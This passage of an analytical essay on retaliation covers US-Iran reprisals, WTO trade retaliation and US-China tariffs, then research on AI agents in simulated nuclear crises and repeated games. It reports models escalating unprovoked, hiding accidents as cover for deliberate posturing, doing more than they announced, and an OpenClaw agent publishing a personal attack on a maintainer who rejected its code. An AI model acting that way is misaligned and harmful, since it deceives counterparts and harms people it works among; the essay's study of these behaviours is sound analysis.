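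On reprisals, Just Security is more persuasive about purpose, the condition that matters most. A reprisal may press an enemy to stop breaking the laws of war, but not to accept terms for ending the war. In March Trump demanded an open strait, and later threats linked the destruction of every power plant and bridge to Iran's refusal of a peace deal. The claim that the strikes were a last resort also looked premature, since Trump postponed them on the day Lawfire was writing, citing productive talks that Iran denied were happening.

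The condition about victims is less settled. The Lieber Institute's 2023 analysis endorsed Yoram Dinstein's view that any member of an alliance may take a reprisal on behalf of another member. That would help the United States justify a reprisal for an unlawful attack on Kuwait, but not for one on a neutral Thai ship. Dinstein would also allow reprisals against the wrongdoer's allies, which would help Iran justify hitting Gulf states that host American bases. The ICRC rejects that extension to allies. The 2023 analysis found the legal support for the ICRC's position somewhat weak but expected the position to prevail, whereas the July primer treats it as settled.

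In July, the United States and Iran widened their targets after a preliminary deal collapsed. American strikes hit bridges, ports and, according to Iran's energy ministry, power infrastructure. Iran's energy minister called a strike on a desalination plant at Jask a war crime, according to the state broadcaster Press TV's *Iran condemns US attack on desalination plant as war crime* (2026). Iran retaliated by attacking infrastructure in the Gulf, according to AFP's *US-Iran fighting escalates with infrastructure targeted* (2026). By 20 July it had hit Kuwait's power and desalination plants four days in a row (Naharnet's *Kuwait says Iran hit several power, water plants on Monday* (2026)). Kuwait gets about 90 per cent of its drinking water from desalination plants, so Iran's retaliation against the United States put the water supply of people in a third country at risk.

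On 22 July Trump announced that each time Iran shot at a ship in the strait, the United States would destroy "ONE BRIDGE OR POWER PLANT", as quoted in AP's *Trump says US will destroy a bridge or power plant* (2026). Just Security's primer says this appears to be a threat of reprisal, the nearest any party came to making one that year. It was better designed than the March ultimatum in one respect, because it named a specific act and a specific response, so Iran could in principle avoid the response by not shooting. But the size of the response did not depend on the harm, so a missile that missed a ship would bring the same response as one that sank it.

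Iran also had to be able to tell which strike was a response to which attack. Colorado Politics' *Trump threatens to blow up one bridge or power plant* (2026) reported that the American command had not publicly disclosed any attacks on power plants. American forces had been striking Iran every night for almost two weeks, so a strike on one more bridge would have been hard to distinguish from the rest of the campaign.

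American strikes paused after 29 July, when Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates urged restraint, according to The Indian Express's *US strikes Iranian rocket launchers on Strait of Hormuz* (2026). These states had a strong interest in a pause because Iran was retaliating on their territory. The pause ended on 30 August, when American forces hit launchers that they said Iran was about to use to lay mines. Iran fired at bases in Jordan within hours.

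Two days later the United States struck about 100 targets. They included two Iranian government tankers, hit under a new "tanker for tanker" policy, according to Gökmen's *US strikes 2 Iranian government tankers amid wider attacks* (2026), which cites the news site Axios. Hitting a tanker in response to an attack on a tanker is closer to a response in kind than hitting a bridge in response to a missile, and easier to measure. Trump called the strikes "very justified" and threatened harder ones if Iran retaliated, according to AP's *US strikes targets in Iran as hostilities flare again* (2026). He was in effect announcing a ban on counter-reprisals, with himself as the judge. Iran regarded the strikes as a new wrong and launched about 25 ballistic missiles and two dozen drones.

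An American official claimed that the strikes had "bought at least a month" of lower danger to shipping because they had destroyed Iranian equipment. Even if he was right, the strikes reduced what Iran could do but did not persuade it to comply.

Just Security's *A Targeting Primer on the Iran War* says a state must announce a reprisal as such. No government in this war did so, so none of the exchanges could qualify under that test. As in Ukraine, the parties preferred to argue that the targets were military. On 17 November Iran's chief negotiator, Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, responded to an American newspaper report that Iranian water projects might serve the military. He declared a "new rule", quoted in Bloomberg's *Iran threatens to strike civilian sites if US does the same*, that any dam, port or power plant near an American or Israeli base is "dual-use", and promised to apply his enemies'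 logic "consistently and even-handedly". If each side adopts the other's widest definition of a military target, civilians lose protection on both sides, and neither government has to admit that it is retaliating against them.

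## Trade retaliation with and without an arbitrator

None of the governments in these wars let an outsider decide whether its enemy had broken the law or how strongly it could retaliate. In trade, most governments have agreed to let outsiders decide both questions. A WTO member that thinks another has broken the trade rules must win its case before it retaliates, and if the two disagree about the amount of retaliation, arbitrators set a ceiling. In 2025 the United States and China raised tariffs on each other without following this procedure, and within ten weeks each had put tariffs of more than 100 per cent on most of the other's goods.

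### From ruling to retaliation

A WTO complaint goes first to a panel, usually of three trade specialists, which rules on whether the accused member has broken an agreement. Until 2019 either side could then appeal to the Appellate Body, the WTO's standing court of appeal. A member that loses gets a "reasonable period of time" to change its law. If it misses the deadline, the two sides have 20 days to agree on compensation in the form of a trade benefit. If they can't agree, the winner may ask the WTO's members for permission to suspend trade concessions, which usually means raising tariffs on the loser's goods. The members grant permission unless all of them, including the winner, agree to refuse it. If the loser objects to the amount of retaliation, arbitrators decide it, and they are supposed to do so within 60 days of the missed deadline. The economist Kym Anderson, who served as an arbitrator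 in the bananas dispute, has described this timetable.

The WTO's Dispute Settlement Understanding, the treaty that sets out these steps, calls retaliation "the last resort". The winner should first retaliate in the sector where the breach occurred. It may turn to other sectors, or to a different agreement such as the one on copyright and patents, only if retaliating in the same sector is impracticable or ineffective.

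Ordinary countermeasures, unlike WTO retaliation, need no ruling or permission first. The WTO's remedies are also narrower, because they aim to change the losing state's conduct from now on and do not repair past harm. *Not So Member-driven After All* (Vidigal, 2025) traces this approach to officials of the WTO's predecessor in the 1950s and 1960s. Under such a system, state A could keep its airports closed until B let the fishing boats back in, but could not keep them closed to make B pay for the spoiled catch.

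### The bananas award

In the 1990s the European Communities favoured bananas from African, Caribbean and Pacific countries and shared out import licences in a way that disadvantaged American distributors of Latin American fruit. The United States, Ecuador and others won a WTO case against these rules. The Europeans revised them, but the United States said the breach continued. On 14 January 1999 it asked the WTO for permission to suspend trade concessions on $520 million of European goods a year. On 3 March, before the arbitrators had finished, it began holding importers liable for 100 per cent duties on that amount of goods. The Europeans complained to the WTO about this.

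In the WTO award *European Communities* (1999), the arbitrators had to decide whether there was still a breach before they could set a limit on American retaliation. The Europeans argued that this was not the arbitrators' job. The arbitrators answered that they could not compare the proposed retaliation with a harm they had not determined, so they examined the revised European rules and found that these still discriminated against American distributors. If the United States had failed to show any harm, they would have set the limit at zero.

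The United States then argued for a loose standard, since retaliation was meant to encourage prompt compliance and nobody could measure trade damage precisely. The arbitrators agreed about the purpose, but held that it did not justify retaliation above the level of the harm, and found nothing in the treaty to support "counter-measures of a punitive nature". Their standard, equivalence, is a strict form of the equal-harm yardstick. Unlike Article 51 of the ILC Articles, it does not take the gravity of the wrong into account.

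The United States included in its claim the fertiliser, pesticides and machinery that American firms would have sold to Latin American plantations. The arbitrators excluded these sales because the lost banana exports belonged to the countries that grew the fruit. If Ecuador and the United States could both claim for the same bananas, the Europeans would face more retaliation than the harm they had done. The arbitrators therefore counted only the American share of the business after the fruit was loaded for export, a cut-off they admitted was "somewhat arbitrary".

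Finally, the arbitrators estimated what American firms would have earned if the Europeans had obeyed the rules. Many import systems would have been lawful, and the estimated loss depended on which one the arbitrators picked.

| Lawful system used for comparison | American loss per year |
|---|---|
| Existing quota, with the licences shared out lawfully (the arbitrators' choice) | $191.4 million |
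| No quotas, only a tariff of 75 euros a tonne | $326.9 million |
| A quota enlarged to 3.7 million tonnes (the American choice) | $362.4 million |
| A quota divided among all supplying countries | $558.6 million |
| Licences given out first come, first served | $619.8 million |

The United States calculated the last four figures at the arbitrators' request. The arbitrators chose a comparison that kept the quantity and price of bananas in Europe unchanged, so they did not have to guess how growers or shoppers would react. Only the American share of the wholesale trade and of the licences would differ. The licences were valuable in themselves because the quota kept bananas scarce and expensive. The arbitrators' comparison was the simplest to calculate and gave the lowest figure, less than a third of the highest. They did not publish their calculations.

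Equivalence also applies to the value of trade, not to the loss. The $191.4 million included licence income, which is nearly all profit. The United States could block European goods of the same value, but most of the price of those goods covers the cost of making them, so equal sums of trade can mean unequal losses. Holger Spamann, in *The Myth of 'Rebalancing' Retaliation in WTO Dispute Settlement Practice*, disputes the common assumption that such retaliation restores a balance between the two sides.

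The United States got permission on 19 April 1999 to retaliate for a little more than a third of the amount it had claimed. The political scientist Marc Froese (2024) reports in *Negative Reciprocity* that it targeted well-known industries such as French cheese and Scottish cashmere, and that European businesses worried about losing jobs over the banana dispute. Ecuador, a banana grower, asked in November 1999 to retaliate for $450 million across goods, services and intellectual property. In 2001 the Europeans promised both countries that they would reform their rules. The reform dragged on, and the Europeans did not reach a final settlement with the Latin American growers until 2012.

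### What authorised retaliation has achieved

Froese examined the 26 disputes in which the WTO had authorised retaliation, 18 of them against the United States. He judged that retaliation played no part in the outcome of four, played an uncertain part in seven, and worked in the rest, including the bananas dispute.

In one of his successes, Congress repealed a 1916 anti-dumping law in 2004, before Japan or the EU had imposed any retaliation. (Anti-dumping rules penalise foreign firms for selling too cheaply.) Another is the long dispute over subsidies to Boeing and Airbus, where a separate standard requires retaliation to be "commensurate" with the subsidy's adverse effects. Kanaga Raja reported that the EU's ceiling in the Boeing case was $3.99 billion a year. Both sides won the right to retaliate, and in 2021 they agreed to a five-year truce, although Froese thinks neither is likely to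 give up its subsidies entirely. He also notes that the United States later revived a method of calculating anti-dumping duties that it had agreed to phase out, and used it against Canadian lumber. "Worked" therefore means that retaliation helped to produce a repeal or a deal, even if the loser did not always obey the ruling.

His count also cannot show how often the losing member would have complied without retaliation. It covers only members that had already ignored a ruling, so it probably includes the most stubborn cases. Retaliation failed to change policy when the public cared about the rule itself, as in the dispute over hormone-treated beef. The United States won the right to retaliate against Europe in 1999, and the two sides settled ten years later with much of the European ban still in place.

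Some of the successes involved very small sums. Under the Byrd Amendment, the United States paid its anti-dumping revenue to the American firms that had complained about foreign competitors. Eight members won the right to retaliate, with $27.8 million a year for the EU and about $11 million for Canada. Congress repealed the law, although losses on this scale were negligible for the American economy. The earlier calculation, in which the wrongdoer must lose more from the response than it gains from the breach, assumed a government that weighs the whole country's gains and losses. Retaliating governments choose goods whose makers have influence in the capital, and the arbitrators' ceiling limits the total but not the choice of goods. The cheese and cashmere makers had no say over bananas, so the method relies on pressuring people who did nothing wrong.

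The EU also varied the pressure over time. When the United States kept a tax break for exporters that the WTO had ruled unlawful, the EU started with tariffs of 5 per cent, worth far less than the ceiling of $4.043 billion a year, and raised them in steps. The tariffs had reached 14 per cent by the time Congress repealed what remained of the tax break.

Vidigal finds in *Remedies and Compliance* that winners of trade disputes seldom carry out the retaliation they are allowed and value it mainly as a threat. The strength of the threat therefore matters, and a small economy may not be able to make a strong one.

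Antigua and Barbuda won a WTO case over American restrictions on online gambling, and with it the right to suspend protection of American copyright and patents, up to $21 million a year. It never used the right, because it depends on American imports and feared that it would hurt itself more than the United States. By 2018 it was asking the WTO's head to intervene, and the United States had offered about $2 million. Brazil received a similar right over American cotton subsidies, capped at $147.4 million a year, and the United States agreed to make annual payments and change its programmes rather than expose its patents. Being allowed to retaliate under a different agreement from the one that was breached gives a winning country more to threaten, but it helped Brazil because Brazil could withstand the dispute. According to a VoxEU column, the members that request the right form a "retaliation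 club", and the largest economies tend to resist rulings.

Some reformers would let the losing member pay money instead of facing retaliation, so that a small winning member would not have to raise its own prices. Critics reply that a rich member could then buy the right to keep breaking the rule.

### An appeal court without judges

Froese suggests that the success of retaliation in anti-dumping cases may be one reason the United States turned against the Appellate Body. The Obama administration blocked one member's reappointment in 2011 and another's in 2016, and the first Trump administration then blocked every appointment. Since December 2019 the body has had too few members to hear a case.

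WTO panels still hear disputes, but a member that loses can now appeal to the Appellate Body, which has no judges. The WTO's members then cannot adopt the panel's ruling, so the winner cannot ask for permission to retaliate. Two Canadian complaints about American duties on lumber have stalled this way. Some members, including the EU and China, have agreed to arbitrate appeals among themselves, but the United States has not joined them.

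The system still works when the losing country chooses not to block it. In November 2021 a panel ruled against American duties on Spanish olives, and Fortune (2021) noted that Washington could veto the result by appealing. The United States neither appealed nor complied. In November 2024 the EU asked to retaliate on $35 million of trade a year, according to Fortune (2024). According to the WTO, an arbitrator allowed $13.64 million after 11 months and set a method for calculating the ceiling if the United States treats other European farm products the same way. WTO members did not authorise the retaliation until December 2025, four years after the ruling.

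The Europeans asked for 2.6 times what the arbitrator allowed, and the Americans had asked for 2.7 times in the bananas case. Both ratios are well above the overestimate of 1.4 used in the escalation model. The claims probably reflect both misjudgement and bargaining, since a claimant expects the arbitrators to cut its figure. But the United States started to act on its figure on 3 March 1999, so that claim was not only a bargaining position.

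### The United States and China, 2025 and 2026

In 2025 the United States and China set their own tariff rates without an arbitrator, and each described its tariffs as a response to the other's conduct. President Trump said his first tariffs were a response to the trade in fentanyl and called those of April "reciprocal", a response to foreign trade barriers. China called its tariffs countermeasures against American bullying.

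| Date in 2025 | American tariffs on Chinese goods | Chinese tariffs on American goods |
|---|---|---|
| February | 10% | 10–15% on selected goods, such as coal and crude oil |
| March | Another 10%, making 20% | 10–15% on farm goods |
| 2–4 April | 34% more | 34% on all goods |
| 8–9 April | The 34% becomes 84% | The 34% becomes 84% |
| 9–11 April | The 84% becomes 125%, making 145% in all | The 84% becomes 125% |
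| 12 May | 10% stays from the April round, 24% suspended | 10% stays from the April round, 24% suspended |

In April China matched the American tariff increases to the percentage point. Trump treated any retaliation against his tariff as a new offence, and had given Beijing a day to withdraw its 34 per cent tariff or face another 50 points. Beijing considered its tariff a permitted response and did not withdraw it.

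The two sides matched each other's rates, but China sells the United States about three times as much as it buys, so equal rates covered very different amounts of trade. The rates also accumulated, since neither side removed an old tariff when it added a new one. They stopped rising after 11 April, when China announced that it would ignore further American increases because American goods could no longer sell in China at a tariff of 125 per cent. The increases ended because there was little trade left to tax, not because a rule or arbitrator set a limit.

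In Geneva on 12 May, both sides cancelled the latest 91 percentage points of their tariffs and suspended another 24. The truce nearly collapsed in October, when China tightened its export controls on rare earths, metals used in electronics and weapons, and Trump threatened a further 100 per cent tariff. The two presidents renewed it in Busan, South Korea, at the end of that month, and it was to expire on 10 November 2026. According to IMF figures quoted in IANS's *China extends suspension of 24 pc tariffs on US imports, port fees* (2026), Chinese exports to the United States fell by 22 per cent between February 2025 and January 2026, and American exports to China by 25 per cent.

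The US Supreme Court, a domestic body, ended part of the American campaign in 2026 by striking down the emergency tariffs. China kept its own 10 per cent tariff. The Business Times' *China extends pause on 24% US tariffs to January, keeps 10% rate* reports that Beijing was watching American plans to replace the emergency tariffs under another law, and that it said it might adjust its countermeasures accordingly. If China's tariffs were countermeasures in the legal sense, they would have to end when the wrong that prompted them ended, but nobody had the authority to tell the two governments whether it had.

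The truce has the same problem. In September 2026, when the two sides agreed to extend it to 10 January 2027, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said China was buying the soybeans it had promised but too few other farm products, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026). China's state-run press urged Washington to stop using new restrictions as bargaining leverage, as in Global Times' *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures*. Unlike the bananas settlement, the truce has no text on which a panel could rule. The two governments have begun to build a substitute, a joint Board of Trade, which first met on 13 November, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. But its members are officials from the two sides, and neither side can outvote the other. Analysts quoted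 in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) still called the détente fragile, pointing to new American curbs on AI chips and an unfinished deal on tariffs.

### How much the arbitrator explains

Arbitration may explain the difference between $191.4 million of tariffs on European goods and tariffs of 125 per cent on almost everything. Arbitrators cut the claims in both cases above by more than 60 per cent, and Froese describes no case in which the target of authorised retaliation responded with tariffs of its own. A ruling settles who broke the rule first, so the loser cannot plausibly call the tariff the first wrong.

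The disputes were also very different from the start. Bananas were a tiny part of trade between two allies, and the Europeans could end the dispute by changing one set of rules. The United States and China are rivals, and the United States objected to the whole pattern of their trade, which no single repeal could fix. Each could also hurt the other in ways that Antigua could not hurt the United States. Governments choose which disputes to take to the WTO, so its cases may be the ones they could bear to lose.

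The tariffs of 2018 offer a closer comparison. When the first Trump administration taxed foreign steel and aluminium, Canada, Mexico and the EU retaliated without waiting for a ruling. Froese argues that they applied what they had learned at the WTO. They taxed goods such as bourbon and Harley-Davidson motorcycles while filing complaints and bargaining. The retaliation mostly stayed limited. The United States lifted the metal tariffs on Canada and Mexico in 2019 and eased those on the EU in 2021, when the EU also shelved a planned increase in its own tariffs. South Korea accepted quotas instead of retaliating and, in Froese's view, got a worse deal. But China, Turkey and Russia also retaliated and won no relief. Turkey tripled some of its duties after Washington raised its tariffs on Turkish steel to 50 per cent and on Turkish aluminium to 20 per cent.

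The same American policy thus led to restrained exchanges with allies and a harsher one with Turkey, all without an arbitrator. Governments that expect to go on trading can limit themselves, at least for a while. But without an arbitrator, they could not get a figure that both sides had to accept or a finding that the breach was over. The United States accepted such rulings for about 20 years and then disabled the court that reviewed them, which suggests that the system lasts only as long as its most powerful members are willing to lose cases.

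## How AI agents retaliate in experiments and in use

Most AI agents run on language models, which learn to produce text from large collections of human writing. Researchers have put these models into simulated nuclear crises and repeated games to see how they respond to attacks and broken agreements. In the crises, models seldom backed down, and some escalated unprovoked. In the games, their responses varied with the model, the language of the prompt and the size of the payoffs. In February 2026, an agent in real use publicly attacked a programmer who had rejected its code.

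### Nuclear crises between models

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

On every turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced what it would do and separately chose its actual move, while its opponent did the same. The models chose from a ladder of 30 steps, which Payne numbered from −95 (complete surrender) through 0 (all forces return to their starting positions) to 1,000 (a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities). The first actual use of a nuclear weapon was numbered 450. The models saw a description of each step but not its number.

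Nuclear threats and strikes seldom made the other side retreat. Payne counted 268 nuclear actions, from alerts upwards, for which he could see the opponent's next move. The opponent de-escalated after 25 per cent of them, and after only 18 per cent of those that were nuclear strikes or higher steps on the ladder. No model chose any of the eight steps that were concessions, even when it was losing. The mildest step any model chose was a return to the starting positions, which models chose 45 times (6.9 per cent of their moves). Retaliation meant to secure compliance can work only if the opponent sometimes complies, and these opponents at most became less violent.

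| Model | Its games with a nuclear strike | Its games with a nuclear threat to cities | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

GPT-5.2's behavior changed most between games with and without a deadline. Without one, it usually held back and lost, and the median of its highest steps was 175, the forward deployment of nuclear weapons. When the game ended on a fixed turn, the median was 900. Payne suggests that OpenAI's training, in which people rate a model's answers, taught GPT-5.2 a high threshold for escalation rather than a prohibition on it. He could not test this because OpenAI does not publish the details of its training.

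The rules of the game explain part of the escalation. On each turn, the side that had escalated further gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead won the game. A model that answered each attack with an equal one could at best keep its territory, and a model that made a concession while its opponent attacked would lose some. The prompts also encouraged escalation. One warned that backing down would cost a leader his allies. Another told both leaders that whoever struck first would probably survive and whoever hesitated would face annihilation.

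But the rules allowed restraint. In the scenario about allies, GPT-5.2 played a copy of itself for the full 40 turns, and neither side went beyond announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration. In the same scenario, a game between Claude and Gemini lasted 16 turns and escalated to threats against cities. Both games used the same scoring, so the difference must come largely from the models.

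Payne also added accidents. Whenever a model chose a nuclear step, there was a 5 to 15 per cent chance that the simulation would replace it with one up to three steps higher. The simulation told only the model that had the accident, though that model could explain itself in a public statement. Accidents occurred in 86 per cent of the games. GPT-5.2 launched an all-out nuclear war twice, both times because an accident replaced the lower step it had chosen, while Gemini launched one deliberately.

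A contrite player, the kind that did well in Wu and Axelrod's tests, would have admitted the accident and accepted the consequences. Payne quotes models that instead planned to exploit it. Claude wrote that its accident "may actually provide cover for this deliberate nuclear posturing", and Gemini planned to use its new reputation for recklessness to secure its gains. These models recognized that an opponent could not tell an accident from an attack, and they took this as a reason to stay silent.

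At low levels of the ladder, Claude did what it had announced 84 per cent of the time. It did more than it had announced 70 per cent of the time at middle levels and 60 per cent of the time at high levels. Opponents had a record of these gaps but did not adjust. Claude's announcements would have made poor prior warnings, because above the low levels they usually understated what it then did.

Twenty-one games are enough to show large differences between models but not to measure them precisely. Payne also set deadlines in only some scenarios, and the scenarios described different crises, so he could not fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story.

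### Escalation without a provocation

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier, broader wargame with older models. Eight agents, all using the same model, each led an invented country for 14 turns. On each turn, they could send messages and take up to three other actions, ranging from trade agreements to a full nuclear attack. The researchers tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2 Chat and GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the later training in following instructions and avoiding harm. They ran each model ten times from each of three starting situations.

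The escalation score gave −2 points for a de-escalating action, 0 for one that kept things as they were, 4 for posturing, 12 for non-violent escalation, 28 for violence and 60 for a nuclear strike. Each day's score was the average of the eight countries' point totals. In games with no prior event, GPT-3.5's score rose from 10.15 to 26.02, the largest increase. In some runs the score rose by more than half in a single turn. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons, while GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 Chat used them in one or two of every thousand actions. No model's score fell by a statistically significant amount, but most of the increases between the start and the end were not statistically significant either.

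The comparison between starting situations is more useful for studying retaliation than the trend. The simulations started after one country had invaded another, after one had launched a cyberattack on another, or when nobody had done anything. If the agents had mainly been retaliating, they should have scored much lower when nobody had done anything. But GPT-3.5 averaged 20.9 points in that situation, 21.9 after the invasion and 17.8 after the cyberattack. Claude 2 averaged 4.8, 6.7 and 3.4. Rivera and colleagues told some agents that their countries wanted to change the world order, so even the neutral start contained a conflict of aims. And since only one of the eight countries had been attacked, an average over all eight could hide a sharp response by the victim.

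All five models also built up their armies in every situation, although disarming would have raised a country's political stability and influence. A neighbour may respond to such a build-up by arming too, and neither country will have broken a rule.

### Repeated games

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, each player sees exactly when the other has defected, so retaliation is easier to separate from ambition and fear than it is in a nuclear crisis. Payne describes a 2025 tournament of this game that he ran with Baptiste Alloui-Cros, in which models made nearly 32,000 decisions. Google's model retaliated against defectors, but it also exploited opponents that cooperated, which does not count as retaliation because they had given no cause for it. OpenAI's models kept cooperating even among hostile players, which badly hurt their results, and Anthropic's model adapted to its opponents.

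Elif Akata and colleagues, whose *Playing Repeated Games with Large Language Models* first appeared in 2023, found that GPT-4 defected for the rest of the game after its opponent defected once. Two players who did this would never return to cooperation after a single mistaken defection. But GPT-4 played differently when the researchers told it more about its opponent or asked it to predict the opponent's move before choosing its own, so the severity of its retaliation depended partly on how they prompted it.

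Changes unrelated to the opponent can matter as much. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) tested models on a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which players try to keep their penalties low. Dividing all the penalties by ten leaves the logic of the game unchanged, yet models consistently did worse with the smaller numbers. Models that had low penalties when prompted in English often had high ones when prompted in Vietnamese. GPT-4o and Mistral strongly favoured defection in Vietnamese even when the researchers had given both players cooperative personalities. With the smallest penalties and a Vietnamese prompt, Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to have misread the units and tried to make its penalties as large as possible, a mistake that an opponent could not have told from a deliberate strategy.

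In a group game, LLM agents punished the wrong players. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) describes a ten-round game in which four players decide how many tokens to put into a common pot, see what the others gave and may punish one another. The option to punish supports cooperation in experiments with people, but models of all sizes gained nothing from it because they targeted the most conspicuous contributor. They did this in the first round, before anyone had punished them.

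The models punished generous contributors, as human players sometimes do. Researchers can explain the human behavior as revenge for earlier punishment, but the models were not retaliating, and the wording of the punishment option did not cause their choice of target either. Their punishments did not meet the legal requirement of a prior wrong. If a marketplace let such agents fine one another, honest traders would learn to be less generous.

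*Level-k Players* tests whether models punish for a reason, while *From Apology to Action* (2026) tests whether they repair the harm they do. The second study fixes the results of the earlier rounds of a repeated prisoner's dilemma, then records separately whether a model apologises, whether it pays compensation, what it plays next and how its opponent responds. If a model says it wants to repair the relationship and then defects, the study counts this as a mismatch between language and behaviour. Keeping the four measures separate is sensible because a language model can apologise without giving anything up.

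### A choice between harsh, proportionate and lenient

The prisoner's dilemma offers only one size of punishment, so it cannot show whether a model would respond proportionately. *Towards the Scalable Evaluation of Cooperativeness in Language Models* (Chan, Riché and Clifton, 2023) describes an early game that tests this directly. The model reads a short story about someone who has broken an agreement or harmed another person without justification, then chooses among a punishment that is harsh compared with the harm, one that is proportionate and one that is too lenient. In one story, a knight breaks his oath to a ruler, who may punish him as she likes.

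Chan and colleagues reasoned that a lenient punishment may not deter the next breach and that a harsh one does more harm than compliance requires. They collected 94 usable stories from paid writers and 294 from an OpenAI model, and tested two older families of models, UnifiedQA and GPT-3. Across all their games, which also included sharing money and the prisoner's dilemma, the larger GPT-3 models trained to follow instructions tended to choose actions that could be seen as cooperative. Size made little difference to the other models.

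The test leaves out most of what makes proportion difficult for states. The model is told what wrong was done and who did it, so it does not have to investigate. The writers also decided which punishment was proportionate, whereas A and B would disagree about whether closing an airport matches the seizure of ten boats. A model that picks the middle option may have judged the harm well, or it may have recognised which answer sounds reasonable. The newer crisis studies measure how far a model escalates, but they do not label any step on their ladders "proportionate". The two kinds of test together show that a model can recognise a fair punishment in a story and still exceed its own announced response when it is competing to win.

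### The agent and the maintainer

Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing charts in the programming language Python. In February 2026, an account called crabby-rathbun proposed a change to the library's code. The account belonged to MJ Rathbun, an AI agent that ran on OpenClaw, software that lets a language model act on its own through a computer. Willison (2026) writes in his blog entry *12th February 2026* that the change answered a request for a minor speed improvement. The project had labelled the request a "Good first issue", which usually means a task for newcomers. Shambaugh closed the proposal and, according to Mossdorf's news report *WTF*, cited the agent's own website when he did so.

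The agent replied with a link to a post of about 1,100 words on its blog. The post attacked Shambaugh by name and accused him of prejudice and "gatekeeping". 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* quotes its claim that he had decided that "AI agents aren't welcome contributors". The post drew on research into him and contained obvious factual errors. Shambaugh believes the agent was trying to shame him into accepting the code. The agent later apologised but left the post online.

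The post fails the first condition for a countermeasure, a prior wrong by its target, because Shambaugh owed the agent no duty to accept its code. The agent could at most have answered an unfriendly act with a lawful one, such as taking its code elsewhere. The post also targeted his reputation rather than the decision, and an apology does not end the attack if the post stays up.

It is less clear how far a human steered the agent. Its operator came forward anonymously about six days later. By the operator's account, which Shambaugh published in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the agent was a social experiment to see whether an AI could contribute to scientific software. The operator said they had not ordered the attack or read the post before it appeared. They usually sent the agent a few words at a time, and when it reported a comment on its work, they often answered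 "you respond, dont ask me". After people objected to the post, the operator told the agent to act more professionally. They did not explain why they had kept it running.

Shambaugh set out three possible accounts and gave odds for each.

| Account | Main evidence for it | Shambaugh's odds |
|---|---|---|
| The agent wrote and published the post without instructions | Its code, the attack and the apology fell within 59 hours of continuous activity; it wrote long posts faster than a person could; its style differed from the operator's; it attacked nobody else | 75% |
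| The operator ordered or approved the attack | The operator is anonymous, could have sent messages at any time, has shown no private logs and waited six days | 20% |
| A person wrote the post and posed as an agent | People often pose as agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents | 5% |

The speed and style of the posts are strong evidence that software wrote them, which makes the third account unlikely. They are little help in judging the second, because a person can tell an agent to attack someone in one short message and leave the writing to it. The evidence against such a message is mainly the operator's own word, the apology and the absence of further attacks. That makes an unprompted attack the more likely account, but perhaps by less than Shambaugh estimated. 404 Media also warned that people exaggerate what such agents do by themselves, and the AI Incident Database, which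 lists *Report 6870* (2026) under the incident, says the agent "allegedly" published the post.

Whoever made the decision, the operator had supplied or accepted the instructions behind it. OpenClaw agents read a file, called a "soul", that describes their character. Rathbun's file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included the line "Don't let humans or AI bully or intimidate you". It did not contain a request for malice or any of the tricks people use to get around a model's safety training. Its only restraints were brief instructions not to be offensive or leak private information. The agent could also edit the file, and the operator did not know when some of its most combative lines had appeared. Shambaugh thinks the operator probably wrote some lines and the agent added others.

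### Disposition, role and prompt

Some evidence suggests that AI agents retaliate because of a stable tendency in the model, and some suggests that they do so because the prompt casts them as fighters. A tendency in the model will affect every operator who uses it, but operators can cause or prevent retaliation that comes from the prompt.

Training clearly affects how often models choose violence. In Rivera and colleagues' wargame, GPT-4 almost never did, while about 7 per cent of GPT-4-Base's actions were nuclear strikes. GPT-4-Base justified one strike by noting that many countries had nuclear weapons and adding, "We have it! Let's use it." Models with similar training also respond differently to identical prompts. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models what a government should do in 76 nuclear crises, with five options from no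 escalation to nuclear use. The share of answers that threatened or used nuclear weapons ranged from 8 per cent for Baidu's ERNIE to 23 per cent for Zhipu's GLM. Of the 28 pairs of models, 27 differed significantly.

Jensen and colleagues also tested GPT-5.2, one of Payne's three models, and every model in their benchmark recommended actual nuclear use in under 2 per cent of answers. At 2 per cent per turn, a player would use nuclear weapons at least once in about a fifth of games lasting 11 turns, the average length of Payne's games with a deadline. GPT-5.2 used them in all eight of its games with a deadline. The benchmark asked for a single recommendation, with no opponent to beat and no territory to lose, and that difference in setting seems to have mattered far more than anything fixed in the model.

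The models' choices also depended on which country they were deciding for. Across the models, the rate of nuclear threats and use was 31 per cent for North Korea and 10 per cent for the United States. A quarter of the explanations for China's decisions mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first, so the models were partly reproducing what their training data said about each country. Payne also gave his models a character to play, describing one of the two leaders as unpredictable and fond of dramatic gestures. That description partly explains Gemini's claim that its unpredictability was "a tool, not just a trait". Payne answers that each model played both leaders and kept its own style in either role. His counts support him, because Gemini treated unpredictability as a strategy on 29 per cent of its turns and GPT-5.2 never did.

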